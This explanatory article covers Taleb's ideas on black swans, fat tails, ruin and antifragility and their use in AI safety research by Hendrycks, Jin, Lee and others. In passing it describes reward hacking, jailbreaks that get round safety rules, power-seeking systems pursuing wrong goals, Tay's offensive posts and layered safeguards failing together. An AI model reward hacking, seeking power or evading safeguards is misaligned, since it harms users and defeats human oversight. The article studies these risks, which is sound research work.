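# Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Black Swan and Antifragile ideas in AI safety thinking

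## What did Taleb mean by black swans, antifragility, via negativa and iatrogenics?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is an essayist and former options trader who writes about rare, extreme events and how to act when nobody knows their odds. His best-known books are *The Black Swan* (2007), on the role of such events in history, and *Antifragile* (2012), on things that gain from disorder. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have borrowed much of his vocabulary, including black swans, fat tails, antifragility, via negativa and iatrogenics. Taleb uses most of these terms more narrowly than they do, and some have a mathematical definition.

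### Black swans

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb uses the bird as an emblem for events with three attributes. Such an event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable. A black swan can be welcome, like the spread of the internet. Taleb's other examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc and the stock market crash of 1987.

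The book's most famous illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that humans look after turkeys, so its confidence is highest just before Thanksgiving, when the butcher comes. More data of the same kind would have made the turkey even more confident in its mistake.

The butcher was not surprised, and Taleb (2020) treats this dependence on the observer as a central property of black swans in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a technical companion to the popular books. His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. A footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds* describes the attempt to define an "objective Black Swan", the same for everybody, as the most severe misreading of the idea. Strictly, then, anyone who calls an event a black swan must say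 for whom. The term overlaps with "unknown unknown", a hazard that nobody has identified, but an event that some people knew about can still be a black swan for others.

Whether an event is a black swan depends as much on the observer's statistical model as on the observer's information. Taleb calls a rare and consequential event a grey swan if a person's model allows for it, so one person's grey swan can be another's black swan. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the market move behind the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. A move that large has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under the bell curve (the Gaussian distribution), but 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed alternative that Taleb tries on the same case, so it is sensible to conclude that the fund used the wrong curve.

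### Thin tails and fat tails

How much damage a surprise can do depends largely on the distribution it comes from. Taleb sorts distributions into two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan. Mediocristan has thin-tailed distributions, where no single observation in a large sample can change the total by much. Extremistan has fat-tailed distributions, where a few extreme observations make up much of the total.

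Height and wealth show the difference. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Under a bell curve, two separate three-sigma events are about 1,800 times as likely as a single six-sigma event, so a very bad total usually comes from several bad events. In a fat-tailed domain, a single extreme event is the more likely cause. Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped insurance contract where there is a risk of catastrophe.

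The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto law, which gives the probability that a quantity X exceeds some level x:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^a

Here x_min is the smallest possible value, and the exponent a sets how fast large values become rare. A lower a means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, however large x already is. In one of Taleb's tables, where a is 2, one person in 1,000 has more than $4 million, one in 4,000 has more than $8 million and one in 16,000 has more than $16 million. Unlike the curve for height, this curve never starts to drop faster.

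When a is above 1, the top fraction q of the population holds a share q^(1−1/a) of the total. At a = 1.16, the top 20% hold about 80%, which is the 80/20 rule, and the top 1% hold about 53%.

The mean is hard to estimate under such a law. The true mean is x_min × a/(a−1), which is 7.25 times the minimum at a = 1.16 and 11 times the minimum at a = 1.10, so a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the mean. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Even when it is finite, the sample average converges to it slowly, because the rare values that determine it are mostly missing from the sample. At a = 1.16, about nine observations in ten fall below the true mean. Taleb calculates that under the 80/20 law it takes about 10^11 observations to estimate the mean as precisely as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

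This is why he rejects the common argument that Americans should worry about more ordinary dangers than Ebola because it killed only two Americans in 2016. Deaths from a contagious disease can multiply a thousandfold in a season, while deaths from falling off ladders cannot. If newspapers reported that two billion people had suddenly died, an epidemic would be a far better guess than ladders. A record of few deaths is weak evidence that a risk is small, since a fat-tailed process can look thin-tailed for a long time. One huge deviation is enough to rule out thin tails, but no number of calm days can establish them.

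Taleb argues that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and that fat tails make their consequences worse, so a black swan is not simply a draw from a fat tail. Large surprises are still rare under fat tails. In financial markets, which have fatter tails than a bell curve, most days are calmer than the curve implies and a few are much more violent. Between 75% and 95% of outcomes in these markets fall within one standard deviation of the average, compared with 68% under a bell curve.

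### Ruin

Taleb uses "ruin" to mean a loss from which there is no recovery, and he explains it with a casino. If a hundred people gamble for a day and the twenty-eighth goes bust, the twenty-ninth is unaffected, and averaging over the hundred gives a fair estimate of the odds. If one person gambles for a hundred days and goes bust on day 28, they can't gamble on day 29, so the average over many people is a very poor guide to that person's own future.

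If each exposure carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1−p)^n. A 1% risk taken 100 times leaves a 37% chance of survival, and taken 500 times, less than 1%. Different risks add up in the same way. On Taleb's reckoning, someone who smokes, rides a motorcycle, flies a home-owned propeller plane and joins the mafia is nearly certain to die early, though each risk might look tolerable alone. He writes that "tail risks are not a renewable resource". His version of the precautionary principle uses the same reasoning to require anyone who proposes an action with a risk of systemic ruin to show that it is safe.

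The formula depends heavily on p staying constant. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every exposure, the chance of surviving an endless series is about 98%. So the argument is strongest when people repeat a gamble without getting any better at it.

### Fragile, robust and antifragile

*Antifragile* starts from the idea that it is far easier to see that something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. Even if nobody can compute the odds of the worst events, one can still ask what they would do. Taleb coined "antifragile" for anything that benefits, on average, from variability. In *Antifragility*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, Taleb (2011) argues that this is the opposite of "fragile", although most people would say "robust" or "unbreakable". A robust package survives rough handling, while an antifragile one would be labelled "please mishandle" because its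 contents would improve.

Whether a system is fragile or antifragile depends on how its response to stress curves. If the response is the square of the stress, a steady stress of 5 produces 25. A stress that alternates between 0 and 10 also averages 5, but it produces 0 and 100, which average 50. The extra 25 comes from the variation alone and equals the variance of the stress. The system is antifragile if the response is a benefit, because it gains from variation, and fragile if the response is a harm. If the response were a straight line, variation would not change the average.

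When a curve bends upward (is convex), the average of its outputs is at least as high as its output at the average input, and the reverse holds when it bends downward (is concave). Mathematicians call this rule Jensen's inequality. Taleb's example is a grandmother who does well during two hours at 70°F but might die if she spent one hour at 0°F and the next at 140°F, even though the average temperature is the same.

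Taleb and Raphael Douady (2012) define this formally in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. They set a level K below which an outcome counts as a serious loss. The average shortfall below the centre of the distribution is s, and the part of that shortfall from outcomes below K is ξ. Fragility at K is the derivative ∂ξ/∂s, or how much the serious losses grow when the spread on the bad side grows a little. They prove that, for an object under outside stress, this sensitivity is linked to a response that is concave on the loss side.

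They also argue that anything fragile that has survived must have this shape. A coffee cup suffers less from many light knocks than from one hard knock of the same total force; otherwise the light knocks would already have broken it. Nearly 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 occur every day without causing harm, while a single magnitude 6 earthquake makes the news.

Taleb and Douady call something antifragile only if it gains a lot from variation on the good side and is not fragile on the bad side, so antifragility is not quite the mirror image of fragility. A gamble with a high average return but a small chance of bankruptcy fails the second condition. They call something robust if both extremes are thin.

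The idea is practical because a person can often change an exposure without being able to forecast anything. Taleb describes a firm that bet on calm markets in 2017 and went bust even though its forecast was correct. He explains how this can happen with a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's market move. The contract earns 2 over a week with moves of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, but loses 18 over a week with six days of no movement and then a move of 5, even though the average move is the same.

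Trial and error can have a payoff with the opposite shape. A cook who adds a spice to hummus keeps the new recipe if it is better and drops it if it is not, so the payoff is the result or zero, whichever is larger. If results of +10 and −10 are equally likely, the average payoff is 5; at +20 and −20 it is 10, so the cook does better as uncertainty grows. Taleb (2012) states in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* that this works only while errors do little harm, so experiments that bring down aircraft do not have this payoff.

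Taleb sets two limits on antifragility that readers often overlook. The first is that the stress has to stay within bounds. Organisms benefit from stressors only "up to a point", in the words of the 2011 essay, and *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) defines antifragility as a local property of the response, which holds over some range of doses. Lifting weights strengthens muscle until the weight is heavy enough to tear it. This also limits what a test can establish, because the curvature of a response to small shocks may not carry over to large ones. Taleb also notes that a thing can be fragile to some events and not to others.

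The other limit is that a whole often improves because its parts fail, so the parts that fail don't share the gains. Natural selection is the standard case. Taleb and Douady describe evolution as antifragile because a volatile environment eliminates species whose advantage depended on particular conditions, but the eliminated species don't benefit. In human affairs this becomes a moral problem, since some people can collect the gains from volatility while others bear the losses. Taleb's example is company managers who earn bonuses in good years and pay nothing back in bad ones. His summary of *Antifragile* closes with a commandment against having antifragility at the expense of other people's fragility.

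### Via negativa and iatrogenics

Via negativa, "the negative way", is a theological term for describing God by what God is not. Taleb uses it to mean improving a system by removing what harms it instead of adding something meant to help. He reasons that a single failure can show that a thing does not work, while a long run of successes may still end in disaster, as it does for the turkey that is fed for a thousand days and then killed. He therefore wants research institutions to pay for negative results and catalogue them better.

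Iatrogenics, from the Greek for "caused by the healer", is harm done by treatment. *Antifragile*, as quoted in The Week's *Our iatrogenics problem*, defines it slightly more narrowly as "damage from treatment in excess of the benefits". Taleb extends the word to any well-meant intervention, including in economics and politics. The harm is easy to overlook because it tends to come late, while the benefit is immediate and somebody usually takes credit for it.

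The book gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure, and *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* returns to it. A patient whose pressure is only mildly raised has a 5.6% chance of benefiting, compared with 26% when the pressure is high and 72% when it is severe. The side effects are about the same in all three groups, so about eighteen people with mildly raised pressure risk them for each one the drug helps, compared with fewer than two in the severe group. Taleb advises leaving nearly healthy people alone and treating the very ill much more boldly. Via negativa therefore doesn't always favour doing nothing, and withholding the drug from a patient in the severe group would probably do more harm than giving it.

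## How have Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors used black swans and tail risk?

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, brought much of Taleb's vocabulary into AI safety. He used it in three works, written alone or with others, starting with a 2021 research agenda. The meaning of "black swan" varies among them.

### A research problem for machine learning

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), begins with the problem of "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness", or how to build systems that keep working through rare and extreme events. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and to each other's trades, and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. The other is recognising stop signs. A car that drives itself has to recognise a stop sign that is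 tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, but ignore one that is on a shirt, on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. By 2021, petabytes of driving data had not made self-driving cars reliable in such cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three remedies. Researchers could build benchmarks that push systems to their breaking points, using sudden shocks that permanently change a simulated world, or feedback loops in which a system's outputs alter its surroundings. They could also train models on simulated extremes and other highly unusual data. Since nobody can anticipate everything during training, models should keep adapting after release. Of the three remedies, only adaptation addresses events that nobody has imagined, because researchers have to think of an extreme event before they can simulate it.

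The agenda cites Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* for the claim that rare events have extreme effects, and cites both that book and *The Black Swan* when it calls for systems that withstand black swans. It cites *Antifragile* only once, for the idea that models should improve from novel experiences. For the claim that black swans are inevitable, it cites a 1998 publication on strengthening buildings against earthquakes rather than Taleb.

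An appendix separates ideas that the main text combines. Hendrycks and colleagues list five abstract hazards: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (dangers that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine), long tails, and adversaries. A table shows which hazards each research problem would reduce, and work on black swans and tail risks is marked for all of them except adversaries. Long tails and unknown unknowns have separate columns because an extreme event need not surprise everyone. They write that the 1987 stock market crash was a known unknown to a few people and an unknown unknown to nearly everybody else. This is close to Taleb's view that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer.

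The main text of the agenda hardly mentions human extinction. In comments for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit to avoid alienating machine learning researchers. He also gave a more serious reason to care about black swans than the stop sign example: a powerful system that meets a novel or extreme event might start to competently pursue the wrong goal, rather than simply stop working.

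### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss existential risk openly. They define a tail risk as a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences, and an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. To measure reliability they adopt a unit that the mathematician Terence Tao had proposed a year earlier. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

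k = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. The unit doesn't measure how bad a failure is, so a chess program and a self-driving car can both have three nines but pose very different risks.

Most products have a level of reliability beyond which people can accept the remaining risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such level, because humanity could not recover from a single failure. They assume, as a simplification, that a catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate. Adding a nine of reliability, for example by cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, then makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, or 1,000 years instead of 100. They conclude that adding nines does not bring steeply diminishing returns.

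This is Taleb's argument about ruin in another form, but the conclusion depends on what one measures. If the yearly risk starts at 1%, one more nine raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%, and the next raises it to 99%, so the gains shrink quickly for anyone who cares mainly about this century. The gains also shrink if other dangers remain. If everything except AI carries a yearly existential risk of 0.1%, cutting the risk from AI from 1% to 0.1% would raise humanity's expected lifetime from about 91 years to 500. Another nine would raise it to about 909, and even perfectly safe AI could not raise it above 1,000. The case for adding more nines is therefore stronger for total existential risk than for AI risk alone.

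Black swans are less prominent here than in the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and Mazeika still include them in their definition of robustness research, but none of the twelve research problems in their appendix is about them. Anomaly detection partly covers them, since it aims to spot unknown unknowns and unexpected rare events, and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail) has its own entry. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't explain the change. Hendrycks had described black swan robustness in the newsletter as a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness, which may be why only the harder problem stayed on the list.

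### A looser definition and a lottery

Hendrycks later included a long section on rare events in a textbook on AI safety. He defines a black swan as a tail event that was "largely unpredictable to most people before it happened". A large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people expect one eventually, even if they don't know when. COVID-19 counts as a black swan, although epidemiologists had warned governments about pandemics for years.

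The textbook presents this looser definition as a practical alternative to a stricter one, under which nobody could have anticipated the event. Neither is quite Taleb's, because for him whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, not on what most people expected. In Taleb's terms, COVID-19 was a grey swan for the epidemiologists, whose models allowed for it, and a black swan for people who had never considered it. The looser definition is easier to use in a classroom, but it hides that some people had the relevant knowledge and others did not act on it. It also fits badly with the textbook's description of black swans as unknown unknowns, since the epidemiologists knew such a pandemic was possible.

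A lottery in the same section shows why rare losses make cost-benefit analysis unreliable. Each play wins $15 with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise the player loses $10,000:

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.985

The bet is worth about $4.99 on average. If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead, it loses $15.05 on average. It breaks even at about 0.15%, so misjudging the risk by 0.05 percentage points can make a bad bet look like a good one.

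In 100 plays, someone facing the 0.1% risk has a 90% chance of never losing, and someone facing the 0.3% risk has a 74% chance. A long winning streak is therefore weak evidence of which lottery someone is playing. Many real cases are harder than this example, because the player here knows exactly how large the loss would be. With a fat tail, the size of the worst loss is also uncertain.

### Are odd stop signs a fat tail?

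Hendrycks usually writes "long tail" where Taleb writes "fat tail". The 2021 agenda uses "long tail" for two different things, because it defines long-tail hazards as "unusual or extreme events" and an event can be unusual without being extreme.

Word counts, which the textbook lists as a long-tailed quantity, show the difference. A few words such as "the" make up a large share of any English text, which is a fat tail in Taleb's sense. Thousands of other words each appear rarely, and they form a long tail of cases. Odd stop signs resemble these rare words. Each kind is rare in the data, but its rarity does not indicate how much harm a mistake would do.

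*Tail Events and Black Swans*, on the AI Safety Book website, explains in its review questions that shark attacks are thin-tailed because one shark can't attack many people at once, while wildfires are long-tailed because fire spreads from tree to tree. By the same reasoning, a single crash caused by a car misreading a sign is thin-tailed, because it may kill several people but cannot kill a million.

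The record of the robotaxi company Waymo supports the distinction. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 183 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers. The comparison is limited because the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

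Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had used them. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

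Police holding back traffic are much like the officer with the upside-down stop sign, so the problem the agenda described in 2021 remains five years later. Yet the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so a system can handle a long tail of cases badly without causing a fat tail of harm.

There are good arguments for Hendrycks's position, however. The Flash Crash, which appears in the same passage as the stop signs, does look fat-tailed, because feedback let a small disturbance grow. And if a whole fleet of cars runs the same software, one faulty update could cause crashes in every city on the same day. Waymo's mileage is weak evidence about that danger, since millions of miles on one version of the software are a single trial of whether that version has a fault affecting every car.

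The best reply is in the Alignment Newsletter. If an unfamiliar situation makes a powerful system pursue the wrong goal, the harm depends on what the system can do and isn't limited by how unusual the situation is. A long tail of unusual situations can then lead to a fat tail of harm. The stop sign is a poor illustration because a car can do so little damage. Hendrycks and colleagues call driving only a preview of the harder problem.

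### Can anyone measure the nines?

A target of four nines is only useful as a guarantee if someone can check whether a system has reached it. Suppose that a system passes n independent trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p, a tester needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

Demonstrating four nines of reliability therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and five nines takes about 300,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for four nines to about 47,000. Even the lottery player would need about 2,000 plays without a loss to be 95% confident that the bet was favourable. If the true risk were 0.1%, the player would have only about a 14% chance of such a run.

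These figures assume that the trials come from the same conditions as real use. A black swan comes from outside the conditions the tester had in mind, so even 30,000 trials without a failure may not include anything like it. Existential risk is even harder to test because nobody can run the trials. The textbook suggests that a negligible risk might be less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century. Establishing that from a track record alone would take about 30,000 centuries without a catastrophe.

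Engineers partly solve this problem by testing the parts of a system separately and combining the results. Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, each of which misses 1% of dangerous actions. About 300 trials without a miss are enough to support that figure for each safeguard. If the safeguards fail independently, both will miss the same action once in 10,000 times. That is 99.99% reliability, or four nines, with a small fraction of the testing needed to show it directly. This is one attraction of "defence in depth", the layering of safeguards that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

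The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If one action in 1,000 is strange enough to defeat both at once, the combined failure rate is about 0.11%, or slightly less than three nines of reliability. Making each safeguard better at handling ordinary cases would barely help. Black swans are likely to cause this kind of shared failure because designers with the same blind spot tend to leave the same gap in every safeguard.

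Stress tests concentrate on hard cases, so each trial can reveal more than a day of ordinary use would. They can also show that a system has improved without establishing its overall reliability. For example, a method that halves the failures on a demanding test adds about 0.3 nines on that test, whatever the system's reliability elsewhere. Nines are therefore useful for setting goals and comparing methods, but testers can't use a high number of nines to certify that a system is safe against events they never considered.

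### Would an AI catastrophe be a black swan?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If a black swan has to be largely unpredictable to most people, a catastrophe that most people already worry about doesn't seem to qualify.

One could answer that worrying about an outcome is different from predicting it, since people can worry about something they consider very unlikely, and few of the people polled could say how or when it would happen. But the textbook's own earthquake example counts against this. Nobody can say when the next great Californian earthquake will happen, yet the textbook excludes it from black swans because people know it is coming.

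Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that some experts' estimates of existential risk from AI over the next century were in the single-digit percentages. Anyone who gives such an estimate considers an existential catastrophe possible, so it would be a grey swan for them under Taleb's definition. It would be a black swan only for people who had ruled it out or never thought about it.

The "black swan" label fits better when it refers to a particular route to disaster. The textbook mentions a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict as trading programs escalated the Flash Crash. Probably few of the people who told Quinnipiac they were worried had this in mind, and it could surprise most of them. There may also be routes that no researcher has thought of. An AI catastrophe could then be a known risk in general and a black swan in its details, much as a government can expect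 a pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it.

The best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe may be better described as "dragon kings" than as black swans. The physicist Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes, uses the term for an extreme event too large to fit the pattern of smaller ones because a different mechanism produces it. He argues that such events can sometimes be predicted from signs that the mechanism is at work. Researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI usually describe a mechanism of this kind, such as a system that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. If they are right, statistics on today's AI accidents would be little help in estimating the danger, and it would make more sense to look for early signs of power-seeking.

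Developers can build specific tests and safeguards against dangers they have identified, but they can only take general measures, such as limiting a system's permissions, against those they haven't. Calling every AI catastrophe a black swan would make work on specific tests and safeguards look hopeless, and it would give an excuse to anyone who had ignored the warnings.

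## Can an AI system, or the work of making AI safe, be antifragile?

"Antifragile AI" can mean either that a model itself improves through the shocks it meets or that the people around it do. In the second sense, developers, testers and regulators learn from each failure and make the next system safer, even if the model that failed does not improve.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists antifragility as one of eight principles of safe design and applies it to both teams and AI systems. A team that studies its failures and prevents repeats is antifragile, and so is an AI that keeps learning after release and avoids its earlier mistakes. The textbook also warns that such an AI may be harder to control. Its example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to improve by talking with people on Twitter and released there in 2016. Tay soon posted racist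 and sexist remarks, some of which it apparently came up with on its own, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

Tay was fragile in Taleb's terms, since hostile users made it worse, although the textbook calls it antifragile. A system that changes under stress can get better or worse, and here the people who supplied the stress chose which. Microsoft could still learn from the episode, so an AI system's failure to be antifragile can contribute to the antifragility of safety work.

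### An algorithm that copes with constant change

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, gives the first claim a mathematical form. The setting is online learning, where an algorithm makes a choice, sees what it cost and chooses again while the costs keep changing. Its "dynamic regret" is what it paid in total, minus what a better-informed sequence of choices would have cost:

R = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

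Here ℓ_t is the loss function in round t, a_t is the algorithm's choice and u_t is the choice it is compared with, which may change once every K rounds. If V is the total amount of change in the environment, Jin calls the algorithm antifragile of order K when its regret is R = h(V) and h is strictly concave, so that each extra unit of change adds less regret than the one before. This is harder to achieve when K is small. At K = 1, u_t can change in every round, and Jin writes that success would imply the ability to predict perfectly.

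Suppose that h(V) is the square root of V and the best choice shifts by one unit every ten rounds. After 1,000 rounds, V is about 100 and the regret is 10, or 0.01 per round. After 100,000 rounds, V is about 10,000 and the regret is 100, or 0.001 per round. The algorithm's regret per round keeps falling even though the best choice never stops shifting.

This is weaker than what Taleb means. The total regret still rises with every change, and it has to, because a concave curve that turned downward would eventually fall below zero, which Jin's definition rules out. The definition does share the curvature of Taleb's. In the same example, a steady V of 100 gives a regret of 10, while a V that is equally likely to be 0 or 200 gives an average regret of about 7. Jin presents the definition as a complement to Taleb and Douady's, and notes that theirs also limits how much volatility a system can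 take before it fails for good.

Known theorems suggest that no algorithm can meet the definition in the worst case. If the best choice moves at random, nobody can predict it, and regret grows in proportion to the change. Jin replies that real environments have more structure than these proofs assume. Demand for electricity, for example, may switch between a few hidden conditions. An algorithm that has learned each one can recognise it when it returns, so further switches add little regret.

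Jin draws on several branches of machine learning that exploit such structure or prepare for its absence. They include forecasting, "safe exploration" (trying new actions within limits that keep the system out of danger), continual learning (gaining new skills without losing old ones) and meta-learning (practising on many tasks to learn the next one quickly). A system could also keep varied behaviours in reserve in case its usual one fails, as a damaged robot might switch to another way of walking. Deliberate attacks during training could prepare the system for later ones, much like a vaccine.

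However, the structure this reply relies on helps with conditions that resemble earlier ones, and black swans don't. Jin concedes that assuming smooth or predictable change may rule out surprises, and that the methods for hidden conditions fall short when new conditions keep appearing. The paper offers a definition and a research programme but no experiments, and whether any practical algorithm can gain from real surprises remains open.

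### The gap between the model and the world

A year later, in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jin and Lee (2025) moved the argument from the algorithm to the community that builds and tests AI. They criticize static tests, which a system passes once before release. Such tests cover only the scenarios their designers thought of. A system may also learn to score well without doing what the designers wanted (reward hacking), or fit one environment so closely that it fails elsewhere, which Jin and Lee call over-alignment. Attackers also adapt, often finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) within days of an update.

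Jin and Lee compare the real world with the world as the system or its makers perceive it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If π* is the policy that is best in reality and π† is the one that looks best in the perceived world, the gap is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

where V is a policy's average value in the real world. They define a black swan as a large gap.

For example, suppose an AI agent can update a company's servers quickly, for a benefit of 10, or carefully, for a benefit of 8. The quick way has a 1% chance of wiping the company's records, a loss of 1,000, but the agent puts that chance at zero. It therefore expects 10 from the quick way and chooses it. The real value is

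0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1

so the gap is 8 − (−0.1) = 8.1. Jin and Lee prove a lower bound that gives the same answer here. The agent overrates its own policy by 10.1, misjudges the careful one by nothing and sees an advantage of 2 in its own, and 10.1 − 0 − 2 = 8.1.

If the chance of a wipe is only 0.1%, the quick way is worth 8.99 and really is the better choice. The gap is zero, even though the agent still assigns a wipe zero probability. When one happens, it is a black swan in Taleb's sense for anybody who also thought it impossible, but not by Jin and Lee's formula. The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, since a system that overlooks a large everyday gain has a large gap without any rare event. It measures the average loss from a wrong picture of the world, which is useful to know but isn't the same as surprise.

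Jin and Lee call black swans inevitable in complex AI systems, but their theorem proves only that a certain kind of mistake is possible. In any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a wrong picture of the environment whose best policy is disastrous in reality. This doesn't prove that every developer will make such a mistake. To support the stronger claim, they point out that researchers dismissed several kinds of attack on AI systems as unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated them. That history is a good reason to expect more surprises.

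Under their definition, a system is antifragile if its average gap to date falls over time, and fragile if the average rises. If engineers correct the server agent after its first year, the yearly gaps are 8.1, 0 and 0, so the average falls from 8.1 to 4.05 and then 2.7, and the agent qualifies as antifragile. It would also qualify if the engineers had read about the danger in a manual, because the definition doesn't require volatility. A system can even qualify by performing terribly at first and then less badly. This is closer to "learning" than to Taleb's idea.

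Most of Jin and Lee's remedies are for organisations. They say developers should repeat their tests at set intervals, add new attacks to them, and invite outside red teams to attack their systems to find weaknesses. They also say developers should study near misses and simulate unusual conditions. Finally, they suggest a public register of AI failures, like the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number.

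Jin and Lee answer three objections. The first is that regular updates already do all this. They reply that new weaknesses can appear faster than any cycle of patches, which is a problem for their own programme too, unless it runs faster than the weaknesses appear. The second is that some risk is acceptable in return for simple, one-time certification. They reply that a once-in-a-decade disaster is almost certain over a long period, and a yearly chance of 10% does compound to 96% over thirty years. The third is that safety needs caution rather than experiments. They would keep the ordinary safeguards and confine the shocks to simulations and small trials, where failures are recoverable. The paper doesn't test any of these arguments.

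### Black swans in a world that stays the same

Jin and Lee took their theorems from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues argue that an event can be a black swan in an unchanging environment if people misjudge both its likelihood and its reward, whereas the usual explanation in machine learning is that the environment changed. In their definition, people treat a small but real chance as zero and also underestimate the loss by more than a set amount. Taleb's turkey is close to this case, since the farmer's plans never changed.

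They borrow the two errors from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and odds. They illustrate the errors with an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Most people would buy it, even though the average loss is only 10. The example is awkward because a rare loss is a black swan only if people ignore it, and these buyers take it too seriously.

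Lee and colleagues prove that an agent's distorted picture of the world does no harm in a one-step problem where every action has a fixed reward, as long as the picture keeps the rewards in the right order. They also show that a distorted picture can lead to the wrong choice in a problem with three states and two steps. Their main theorem is that more experience brings the agent's estimates closer to its distorted picture, not to the world. Under certain conditions, some error therefore remains however much experience the agent gets.

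The theorem assumes that the distortion stays fixed, so it applies to agents that never question how they see things. If AI developers are such agents, more data won't be enough and they will need outsiders who see the risks differently, which is an argument for organisational antifragility.

The paper has no experiments, and its main real-world example is doubtful. Lee and colleagues write that only investors' perception of Lehman Brothers changed in the 72 hours before its 2008 bankruptcy. But a bank depends on its lenders' trust, and its situation changes when they lose confidence, so this was hardly an unchanging environment.

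### Can AI agents learn from their failures?

Some experiments from 2026 bear on the first claim. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that fail partway through a task, for example by repeating an action or calling a software tool incorrectly. The system, also called Sentry, runs alongside the agent. When it detects a failure, it guides the agent's recovery with matching lessons from a separate playbook. It adds a new lesson to the playbook only if the agent recovers.

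The lessons also helped on tasks that were new to the agent. But when Ji and colleagues showed the agent the whole playbook all the time, its performance fell, because lessons do harm when the failure they describe is absent. Stress can therefore improve an AI agent, but the gain depends on when the agent sees the lessons. These were small failures in the middle of a task, not black swans. Sentry's rule for adding lessons also prevents it from learning anything new from a failure that the agent can't recover from.

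*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) is more cautious about groups of AI agents. It proposes a statistical test of whether their response to stress is compatible with later antifragile adaptation, and does not claim that they improve immediately. A positive result would show only that the agents might gain from stress.

### Could AI make society less antifragile?

In *A blindspot of AI ethics*, Loi and van der Plas (2020) worry about the society that uses AI. Prediction systems learn from past data and favour whatever succeeded before. Loi and van der Plas argue that if most organisations follow these systems' advice, society will lose the errors and oddities that let it benefit from surprises. For example, most new restaurants fail, but diners benefit because so many owners are willing to try.

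In one imagined example, Alexander Fleming uses software that recommends the research most likely to reach a leading journal. He hurries to start on it and has a student tidy the laboratory, so he never discovers penicillin. In another, the games company Atari rejects the young Steve Jobs because its hiring software was trained on the personalities of earlier high achievers.

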